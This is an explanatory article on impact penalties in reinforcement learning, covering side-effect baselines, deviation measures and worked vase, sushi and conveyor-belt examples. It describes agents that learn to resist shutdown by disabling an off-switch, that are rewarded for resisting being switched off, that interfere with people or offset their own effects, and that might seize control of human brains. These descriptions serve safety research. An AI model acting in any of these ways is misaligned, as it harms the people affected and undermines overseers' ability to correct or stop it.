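# Safety criteria as loss terms: measuring and limiting how much an AI system's plans change the world

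## Side effects and the extra term in the objective

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective that grows with how much the system changes the world. Designers use one when the objective describes a task, such as moving a box, but omits nearly everything the system should leave alone while doing it. Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns to act to maximise numerical reward. The terms impact regularisation, low-impact AI and side-effect avoidance refer to roughly the same idea.

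### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the stock example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. In a version with invented numbers, the robot gets 12 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for every move. The short route takes two moves and breaks the vase, for a total reward of 10. The long route takes four moves and avoids the vase, for a total of 8. Standing still has no penalty, so doing nothing gives a total of 0.

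Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) uses a version with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The actions are a move in any direction and the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. Moving onto the vase's square leads with probability 1 to a state in which the vase is broken.

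A world model is a description of those probabilities, which either the designer writes or the agent learns. An agent with a world model can plan by working out what a route would do before taking it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points to this simplification for known environments. Planning matters for limiting side effects because an agent without a model may have to break a vase to find out that vases break.

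A policy is a plan that covers every contingency. For every state, it specifies an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the world passes through. On the short route, the trajectory continues after the robot reaches the door, and the vase is still broken in those later states.

The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the total reward that it earns on average from there on:

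$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route is worth 8.9 and the long one about 5.3, so discounting widens the gap between them from 2 to about 3.6. From here on we use $\gamma = 1$ to keep the numbers round.

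A second function, $Q_\pi(s, a)$, gives the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. If the robot always finishes by the quickest route still open, stepping towards the vase has a $Q$ of 10 and stepping aside has a $Q$ of 8. An agent that maximises reward takes the action with the larger $Q$.

So the robot breaks the vase, because nothing in the sum refers to it, and would do the same if the long route earned 9.99. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. Better learning does not solve this problem, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term "side effect" to effects that would remain even if an oracle found the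 best possible policy for the stated reward. Accidents that happen during training because the agent is still learning are a different problem, known as safe exploration.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and that the stated reward does not mention. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why the first condition matters by comparing the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but no one can make an omelette without breaking eggs, whereas the robot can reach the door without breaking the vase. A useful criterion has to prevent the robot from breaking the vase but still allow a cook to break eggs for an omelette.

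### Why not list what the robot must leave alone?

A penalty of 5 for breaking the vase lowers the short route's score to 5, so the robot takes the long route, which scores 8 and leaves the vase intact. But the room also has electrical sockets that the robot could short out and walls that it could damage, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every such disruption. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) call the explicit listing of safety constraints labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to carry over from one setting to another.

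The more capable an agent is, the longer its list of prohibited side effects has to be. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) starts with a goal that has the condition "don't kill anyone". As the system becomes more powerful, its designers have to add a clause against imprisoning people, then one against reducing their happiness or their sense of liberty, and so on with no obvious end. The list has to cover whatever the agent is able to do, which is hard for the designer to know.

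Lindner and colleagues split the reward that the designer really wants into two parts, one for the task and one for how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. People who build a robot to deliver boxes have thought about delivering boxes, so they tend to get the task part roughly right. The environment part has to specify what should stay the same, which is a version of the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

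Two observations support a general term. First, side effects resemble each other more than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing, so Amodei and colleagues hope that a solution for one would transfer to the other. Second, people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the missing part of the reward. The assumption that change is usually harmful seems reasonable in a tidy office but not in a flooded basement, where almost any change would be an improvement and the penalty would discourage it.

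### The general form

Lindner and colleagues write the objective in a form that covers most of the proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline state $b_t$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent gives up to reduce that distance by one.

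Suppose the baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had stood still, and $d$ adds one unit for a moved box and one for a broken vase. The formula applies the penalty at every step, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we apply it once, at the end.

| Plan | Stated reward | Change | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 4 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | −10 |
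| Long route | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight below 2 the robot still breaks the vase, and with a weight above 8 it does not deliver the box. Any weight in between gives the behaviour the designer wanted without mentioning the vase in the reward, although the deviation measure does include it. Designers using this approach hope that a measure general enough to cover vases will also cover the sockets and the walls.

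The width of that window depends on the measure, and tuning the weight can't make up for a bad measure. If moving the box counted as five units of change and breaking the vase still counted as one, the robot would break the vase until $\lambda$ reached about 1.67 and stand still at higher values, so no weight would make it take the long route.

Every version of the formula requires a choice of baseline, deviation measure and weight. The baseline might be the room before the robot started or the room as it would be if the robot had not intervened. The measure might count altered objects or, as in relative reachability, states that the agent can no longer reach. The weight makes the term a penalty rather than a flat prohibition, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty and allow necessary side effects, such as a cook breaking eggs.

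Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, while much of machine learning minimises a loss. The two differ only in sign, so subtracting a penalty from the reward is the same as adding a safety term to the loss, which becomes $L = -R_{\text{spec}} + \lambda d$. At $\lambda = 4$ the short route has a loss of −2, the long route −4 and inaction 0, so the long route has the lowest loss, just as it had the highest total in the table. A system need not minimise this loss strictly. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) combines several safety criteria into a loss and then draws actions at random, with lower-loss actions more likely, on the grounds that strictly optimising any such criterion could itself have unintended consequences.

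### Which change, and whose loss?

So far $d$ has measured what a plan does. A designer might also care about what the agent *could* do in the situations the plan leads to. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if the robot never intends to use the water there. The expected change from that plan is close to zero, but having the water in the room makes it possible for the robot to ruin the equipment.

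The expected change is the average of $d$ under the policy $\pi$ the agent will follow, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]$. The largest possible change is the maximum of that average over every policy available to the agent, $\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[d]$. Suppose the box robot had a third route, through a storeroom with 200 glasses on the shelves. If it steered well, the expected change would be one unit, for the box, but the largest possible change would be at least 201, because the robot could also break every glass.

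A penalty on expected change relies on a correct forecast of the agent's own behaviour, so it gives no protection when a fault makes the agent behave differently. A penalty on possible change covers that case. *Non-maximizing policies* proposes one such penalty, disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world's future if an internal failure or a change of aim led it to try. However, this penalizes the agent for abilities it may never misuse, and some tasks require those abilities.

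Designers must also decide whether the measure should distinguish good changes from bad ones. A neutral measure counts all change alike, so it would penalize a robot for turning off a dripping tap on its way to the door, just as it does for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues concede that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly write that people want low *negative* impact. If a designer could define the negative impacts in advance, the list of prohibitions would have worked, but Armstrong and Levinstein see no way to do this, so they use a neutral measure.

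However, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both free of human values and useful. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all of next year's weather with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both leave the world very different, and it is hard to explain why only the hurricane should count without saying what people care about. Krakovna also cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water was special in some way.

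Krakovna herself raised the objection that if the measure has to contain information about human preferences, teaching the agent those preferences outright might be no harder. She was unsure of the answer, but suggested that a separate term has the advantage that people can inspect it, because it keeps the requirement for low impact apart from the description of the task. In practice, most measures combine a neutral formula with some human judgement about which features or options it covers.

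### Where the idea came from

*The mathematics of reduced impact help needed* (Armstrong, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to contain the first explicit proposal. Armstrong imagined a "master" AI whose only act is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". The code travels down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. That chance gives the master a well-defined alternative, the world in which the disciple never ran. The master maximises a bounded utility (paperclips, up to a thousand) and minimises a penalty for the difference between its forecasts of the two worlds.

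Comparing those worlds atom by atom would be hopeless, since only one of them contains a working AI. Armstrong's main suggestion was to compare them on a huge and deliberately varied set of measurements, such as the GDP of every country and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. He admitted that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos without changing any of the measurements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that the penalty would backfire. Small disturbances spread, so an AI told to keep the world on its original course might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them out. A huge penalty function over the whole world seemed to him likely to produce something that exerts a great deal of power. The objection applies to any measure that compares the state of the world with a fixed alternative and lets the agent reduce the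 difference by acting more.

Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015 and posted in 2017, expressed the idea as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is the weight given to impact. They bounded $u$ and left $R$ unbounded, so that a large enough impact would outweigh any success at the task.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shifted the discussion from superintelligence to more ordinary systems, such as cleaning robots. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented side effects as one of five research problems ready for experiment. It called the penalty an "impact regularizer", after the terms that machine-learning engineers already add to a loss to keep a model simple. It also described a first test, in which an agent has a simple goal, such as moving a block, among vases that are rearranged each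 time. The test measures whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

Leike and colleagues built something close to it the following year, a small grid in which the agent has to push a box aside to reach a goal. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts a further 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The researchers ran two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on this grid and on others with similar hidden scores. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for taking into account what those scores measured.

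## What the world is compared with

The baseline $b_t$ in the general formula separates the changes an agent causes from those that would have happened anyway. Researchers have mostly used three baselines: the state the agent started in, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing for just one step. They introduced the later baselines to fix problems with the earlier ones, but each has created a new problem.

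An example with invented numbers shows where the baselines differ. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break at step 4. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, which it can do at step 2, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The deviation measure $d$ adds one unit for each step at which the vase is whole in either the actual world or the baseline but broken in the other. The agent can rescue the vase and leave it off the belt, rescue it but put it back at step 6 and let it break at step 8, or do nothing.

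### The starting state

The starting-state baseline is $b_t = s_0$ at every step. It is meant to make the agent leave things as it found them, and it works when the agent is the only source of change. It also works on the belt, because the vase was whole at the start. Rescuing the vase and then stopping adds no change, while doing nothing adds 17 units, one for each step from 4 to 20.

Comparing the world with its starting state causes trouble when people want the change. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it if it arrives. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it counts as a lasting departure from the starting state, and the agent can avoid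 that penalty by keeping the food from the customer. This is called interference. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that even the moving hands of a clock would count as change under this baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned interference into a definition. Delete the task reward, so that the agent earns only what the safety term gives it, and call the total that a policy $\pi$ then earns $W_\pi(s_0)$. If $\pi'$ is the policy of doing nothing, the safety term creates an interference incentive when some policy satisfies

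$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent without a task should have no reason to act, so anything it gains by acting is a reward for meddling. In the belt example, with the starting-state baseline and no reward for the rescue, the agent scores $-17\lambda$ for doing nothing and 0 for taking the vase off the belt. It would therefore rescue the vase even if nobody had asked it to, for the same reason that it takes the sushi.

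### Doing nothing since the start

The inaction baseline is $b_t = s_t^{(0)}$, the state the world would have reached by step $t$ if the agent had done nothing from step 0. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by removing the dish.

But in that world the vase breaks at step 4, so a rescued vase differs from the baseline for 17 steps. A vase that goes back on the belt and breaks at step 8 differs for only 4. Rescuing the vase and then stopping scores $50 - 17\lambda$, while rescuing it and then putting it back scores $50 - 4\lambda$. At every positive weight, the agent therefore does better by putting the vase back to break after collecting the reward. Raising the weight doesn't help, because above 12.5 the agent stops rescuing the vase at all.

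This is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects to bring the world back towards the baseline. It is a small, household example of Yudkowsky's objection that an AI might take more actions to cancel its influence.

### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. The baseline is $b_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved as it did up to step $t-1$ and then taken a no-op in place of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, a no-op leaves it there, so the agent receives no penalty for keeping it safe. The penalty counts each effect at most once, when the agent takes the action that causes it.

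In this plain form, the baseline misses delayed effects. When the agent puts the vase back at step 6, the vase is still whole, as it would have been after a no-op. The vase breaks at step 8, but it would also have broken after a no-op at that step, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage.

The usual remedy is to compare inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. If both start right after step 6, the vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage before it happens.

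Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight. For the simplest of their measures, the penalty becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, d\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)},\, b_{t+k}^{(t)}\right),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ and $b_{t+k}^{(t)}$ are the states after $k$ steps of inaction from the actual and baseline states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permanent difference of one unit, a vase that breaks after two steps costs 0.81 and one that breaks after twenty costs about 0.12.

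Without rollouts, the comparison can miss a large effect. Turner and colleagues describe an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within its first two steps, and a single auxiliary goal of staying switched on. After one no-op the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so comparing disabling with one no-op gives a difference of only 1. Comparing it with an actual shutdown gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The version without rollouts left the switch alone only at weights above 1, where it did not complete the task in any of the grids.

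In the belt example, comparing the vase's condition once, at the end of each pair of rollouts, gives the following total change under each baseline.

| Plan | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase and stop | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue it, then put it back | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

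Only two baselines, the starting state and the stepwise baseline with rollouts, make the agent prefer keeping the vase to putting it back. The starting state baseline fails in the restaurant example.

Rollouts can penalize an agent for harm it would have avoided. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it does nothing after take-off, so it can't prepare its landing, and the penalty includes a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. That would make the forecast more realistic, but the penalty would then depend on the agent behaving as predicted. Any rollout also needs a model of the environment, and the agents in these experiments had perfect ones.

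### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on the sushi grid and on a vase grid much like the example above, with a reward of 50 and episodes of 20 steps. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent learns from experience by updating a table of estimated values for states and actions. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They combined each baseline with eight versions of the deviation measure, which differ in whether they consider access to one state, to many states or to rewards, and in whether they count only losses or any difference.

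| Baseline | Versions that took the sushi away | Versions that put the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8, and a sixth some of the time |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The two versions that left the sushi alone under the starting-state baseline did so only because their penalty had no influence on behaviour. They measure only whether the agent can get back to the starting state, which is impossible in this grid whatever the agent does, so the penalty stayed at its maximum. The two that kept the vase safe under the inaction baseline count only options that the agent has lost for good. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it brought no penalty for the agent to offset.

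On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid. Several penalties lowered the score to 0, so agents with a badly chosen baseline did worse than agents with no safety term. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures more convincing, since no weight in that range prevented them, but it makes the successes look better than they would in practice, where a designer has no hidden score to tune against.

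Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of agent, which planned nine steps ahead. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person, and with inaction since the start, it put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise version, it did neither. Two research groups with separate implementations therefore agree on the direction of these incentives. However, they built the grids to provoke these faults, so the results are weak evidence of how often the faults would occur elsewhere.

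### When the agent should undo its effects

In 2020, several of the same researchers recommended against the stepwise baseline, although it looks best on this evidence. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent that has to go to a shop opens the front door of the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. If the measure counts any difference and not only losses, closing the door would even add a second unit of penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the comparison is with a house whose door is shut and whose vase is intact, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing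 the door.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. But the purpose of the rescue was to keep the vase whole, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. No baseline contains that information, so the stepwise baseline discourages the agent from undoing either effect and the inaction baseline encourages it to undo both.

The 2020 paper proposes returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and putting the missing information into the task reward, which should give the agent points in every state where the task is still done. Suppose the belt agent gets 3 points for each step that the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. Keeping the vase off from step 2 to step 20 scores $57 - 17\lambda$, while putting it back at step 6 scores $12 - 4\lambda$. At any weight $\lambda$ low enough for the rescue to be worthwhile,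 the agent now leaves the vase off the belt.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harmful effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns points throughout. And an agent that is rewarded for every step after completing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, since people would fall back on the off-switch if the penalty failed.

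Lindner and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of effect apart with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could not undo effects that follow from the goal, such as the vase staying whole, but could undo anything else. This method requires a goal and a correct graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a distinct goal as an open problem.

### What counts as doing nothing?

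Every inaction baseline needs a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A grid world includes one, but Krakovna (2018) acknowledges in *AI Safety* that no-ops are not always available or meaningful in other environments.

At almost any moment on a winding road, an agent driving a car would crash if it did nothing. A stepwise penalty that counts only losses relative to doing nothing would therefore not discourage the agent from spilling coffee over the seats, since a wreck would be worse. A penalty that counts any difference would also penalize the agent for staying on the road. Comparing with inaction from the start helps if the car was parked then, but Lindner and colleagues note that this also fails when the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

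A software agent halfway through moving a customer database to a new server is in a similar position. "Doing nothing" could mean sending no more commands while the copying jobs it has started carry on. It could also mean switching off both the agent and those jobs, which leaves the records split between two machines. On the second reading, the stepwise baseline lets the agent abandon the migration at that point without penalty. Inaction since the start compares everything with the old, complete database, so the agent can reduce its penalty by restoring it. The owner wants this if the migration has failed, but certainly not if it has just succeeded.

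One alternative is a safe default action, such as following the road or, for the server, returning to the last consistent copy. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy and suggest that experts design one, though they admit that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues disagree. In their 2020 paper, a baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, because the agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. That argument is convincing for the sushi but much less so for the car under a stepwise baseline, where a crash is the default only because the agent was driving fast a moment ago. A safe default avoids this problem, but someone has to design it for each kind of work, and a general penalty was meant to make that unnecessary.

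A second alternative is to ask what a person would have done in the agent's place. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a human, or failing that a chatbot, who answers if the AI does not. The AI then minimises its impact by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which makes it safe but pointless. To avoid this, they compare only worlds with good outcomes. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off, and the owners announce afterwards whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares a world where the AI's choice led to an announcement of success with one where a lucky random choice did. The AI can make success more likely without penalty, but it is penalised if its success looks different from ordinary luck.

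Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal avoids the no-op by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. It reuses the unreliable wire from Armstrong's 2012 post, which now carries the signal that turns the AI on. If $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, the penalty compares the probabilities of future worlds given $X$ with their probabilities given $\neg X$. These conditional probabilities don't depend on how likely $X$ is, so the designers can make the signal almost certain to arrive. The comparison also includes effects of the machine's presence, such as a robot blocking a corridor while it does nothing.

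However, people whose AI failed to start would probably try again, and Armstrong and Levinstein need further devices to stop the AI from taking that into account. For a system that has been in service for years, the alternative is a world in which its owners hired staff or bought something else, and nobody can describe that world in much detail. The comparison also runs from the beginning, so the AI still has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

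### One alternative world or many?

Chance complicates all of these comparisons. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, so any action makes the actual world drift away from the one in which the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or, if the penalty has a lower weight, to cause real harm, because the penalty doesn't separate harm from drift.

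Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and swings a very close election. Nobody could have predicted the changed result from the breakfast, so the AI's impact should count as low. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of this idea.

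Comparing averages has a loophole, though. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others. But an agent that always caught the vase and then broke it itself one time in ten would exactly match the average outcome of inaction. The researchers propose comparing each outcome with what inaction would have led to under the same chance events. In a simulator, this only requires reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates chance events, but they could not say how to do it anywhere else.

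## Measuring change in the state of the world

Given a baseline, the deviation measure $d$ has to express the difference between two states of the world as one number. Comparing them particle by particle would be useless, because anything an agent does moves particles, and the differences multiply over time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of low impact. It matters a lot if the AI escapes and eliminates everyone, but hardly at all if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been. Most measures deal with this problem by comparing either a chosen set of features or the states the agent can still get back to.

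### Distances over chosen features

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the feature approach in a general form. The designer picks $N$ functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, each of which takes a state and returns a number, such as the position of the box. One possible distance is the largest difference in any feature, averaged over chance:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \left|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(b_t)\right|\right]$$

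Adding up the differences is another option. Either way, the units matter. Suppose the robot moves the box 3 metres on every route. On the short route it breaks the vase and spills half a litre of water, and on the long route it pushes a chair 1 metre aside.

| How the differences are combined | Short route, vase broken | Long route, chair moved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, in metres and litres | 3.5 | 4 |
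| Sum, in metres and millilitres | 503 | 4 |
| Largest difference, in metres and litres | 3 | 3 |

Breaking the vase counts as the smaller change if volume is measured in litres, but as by far the larger one if it is measured in millilitres. If only the largest single difference counts, the two routes score the same, because the box has already moved 3 metres and any smaller change adds nothing.

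Natural-looking units, such as displaced mass, don't solve this. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument, in which an AI's work leaves the Earth very slightly unbalanced and so shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the long, varied list of measurements from Armstrong's 2012 post, expanded to millions or billions of entries, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no plan for gaining great power could leave every entry unchanged. Nobody has to measure these features, because the AI only estimates them, and the definitions can be crude. For example, "closing numbers" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. The designers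 must leave out anything tied directly to the AI's operation, such as its own electricity use, but they could include the whole county's.

Two worlds that agree on every feature belong to the same cell. If $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, as before, and $V$ ranges over the cells, the penalty is

$$R = \max_V \left|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\right|.$$

Comparing probabilities filters out some of the chance drift. If the AI can't predict the air pressure in Dhaka, its forecasts of that pressure will be much the same for a world with the AI and a world without it.

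However, the maximum is a poor summary of the difference. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of a million equally likely cells, and the AI would move it into one of a different million, also equally likely. The two futures share no cells, yet $R$ is only one in a million. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be 1, the highest possible value. Adding more features makes $R$ even smaller, because it spreads the same probability over more cells. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

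Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the two probability distributions over whole worlds directly, without using features. The standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite because worlds in which the AI never ran have probability zero once it has been switched on. Other divergences stay finite, but they leave open whether those would work.

Even with good features, the agent can trade one against another. Armstrong discusses this in *Low impact versus low side effects*, where the baseline is a set of worlds with no cancer and no terrible side effects. The AI may be unable to reach any of those worlds and have to choose how to fall short. Taking control of every human brain might bring it closest, because only a few variables would then differ from the baseline.

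### Could an observer tell?

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a test that doesn't depend on a list of measurements. If no record survives of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. By analogy, an AI has low impact if an ideal observer, examining the evidence that remains perhaps fifty years later, can't tell whether anyone ever switched it on.

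An observer with all the evidence might always find some trace of the AI, so the measure is based on how much evidence the observer needs. The observer reads a random fraction $\rho$ of the data, and the measure is the smallest $\rho$ at which the data are expected to be more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose each trace doubles the odds that the AI was on, so that four traces take the ratio past 10. If one record in a thousand carries a trace, the observer has to read about 4,000 records. If one in a million does, the observer has to read about 4 million.

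Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. They also use $\rho$ itself as the penalty $R$, which gets the sign wrong. Because $\rho$ rises as the AI gets harder to detect, a working penalty would need something like $1 - \rho$. A more basic weakness is that traces are not the same as harm, since an AI that wrote a popular song would leave far more traces than one that secretly poisoned a recluse.

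### Listing the permitted changes

*Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post by TurnTrout (Alexander Turner, who later worked on *Conservative Agency*), proposes giving the agent a whitelist of allowed changes and penalising all others. A list of forbidden side effects has no obvious end, and a gap in it lets the agent do damage, whereas a gap in the whitelist only makes the agent miss an opportunity.

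The agent identifies the objects it observes and estimates the probability that each belongs to each class. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is a heap of shards, and its own action reverses those figures. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the agent receives a penalty proportional to that shift unless the change is on the whitelist. Each whitelist entry applies in one direction, so an entry that lets the agent turn dirty plates into clean ones does not allow the reverse. The designer can build the whitelist from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes. A second version represents objects as points in a space that the agent has learned, instead of using named classes. Its penalty is the distance between a change and the most similar change in the examples.

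TurnTrout tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grids, where the agent was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke over 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist finished every grid without a side effect at reasonable levels of sensor noise. But the simulated sensor sorted objects into the correct classes for the agent, which is much of the difficulty in a real room.

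The post describes several remaining problems. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the penalty is zero because the drive is still a hard drive. Damage that happens slowly enough looks like sensor noise. An agent that must not break up a tiled floor could come to see the floor as many separate tiles, and removing them would then not count as breaking anything.

A whitelisting agent is also "clingy": it tries to stop other people's changes as well as its own, much like the agent that takes the sushi. TurnTrout suggests a quota, so that the agent is penalized only for changes beyond the number that would have happened without it. However, a quota limits only the number of broken vases, so an agent that saved one could break another without penalty.

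### Paying only for the final difference

The measures so far can apply at every step, which penalises an agent for temporary changes, such as leaving a door open while it carries a box through. Jobst Heitzig's group, which works on agents that do not maximise, proposes looking only at the end. Their terminal state distance is the expected distance between the last state $s_T$ and the first,

$$\mathrm{TSD}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[d(s_T, s_0)\right],$$

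where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent will actually follow. An agent with a world model computes this backwards from the final states. If the robot ends with only the box moved 90% of the time, at a distance of 1, and with the vase broken as well 10% of the time, at a distance of 2, its terminal state distance is 1.1. The group leaves the choice of $d$ open, so everything about features and units still applies. The comparison with the starting state also brings back the incentive to interfere.

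Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, get a similar result with a penalty that the agent receives step by step, so it suits learning methods that have no model of the environment. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step $t$. In Naiff and Goel's account, the penalty for each step is

$$\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t.$$

The agent pays when the distance grows and gets a refund when it shrinks. Discounting each penalty and adding them up gives

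$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0,$$

because every distance in between appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus. The agent starts at the baseline, so $d_0 = 0$ and only the final distance is left. Suppose the robot opens a door, carries the box through and closes the door, which gives distances of 0, 1, 2 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three discounted penalties are 0.9, 0.72 and −0.891. Their sum is 0.729, or $0.9^3 \times 1$.

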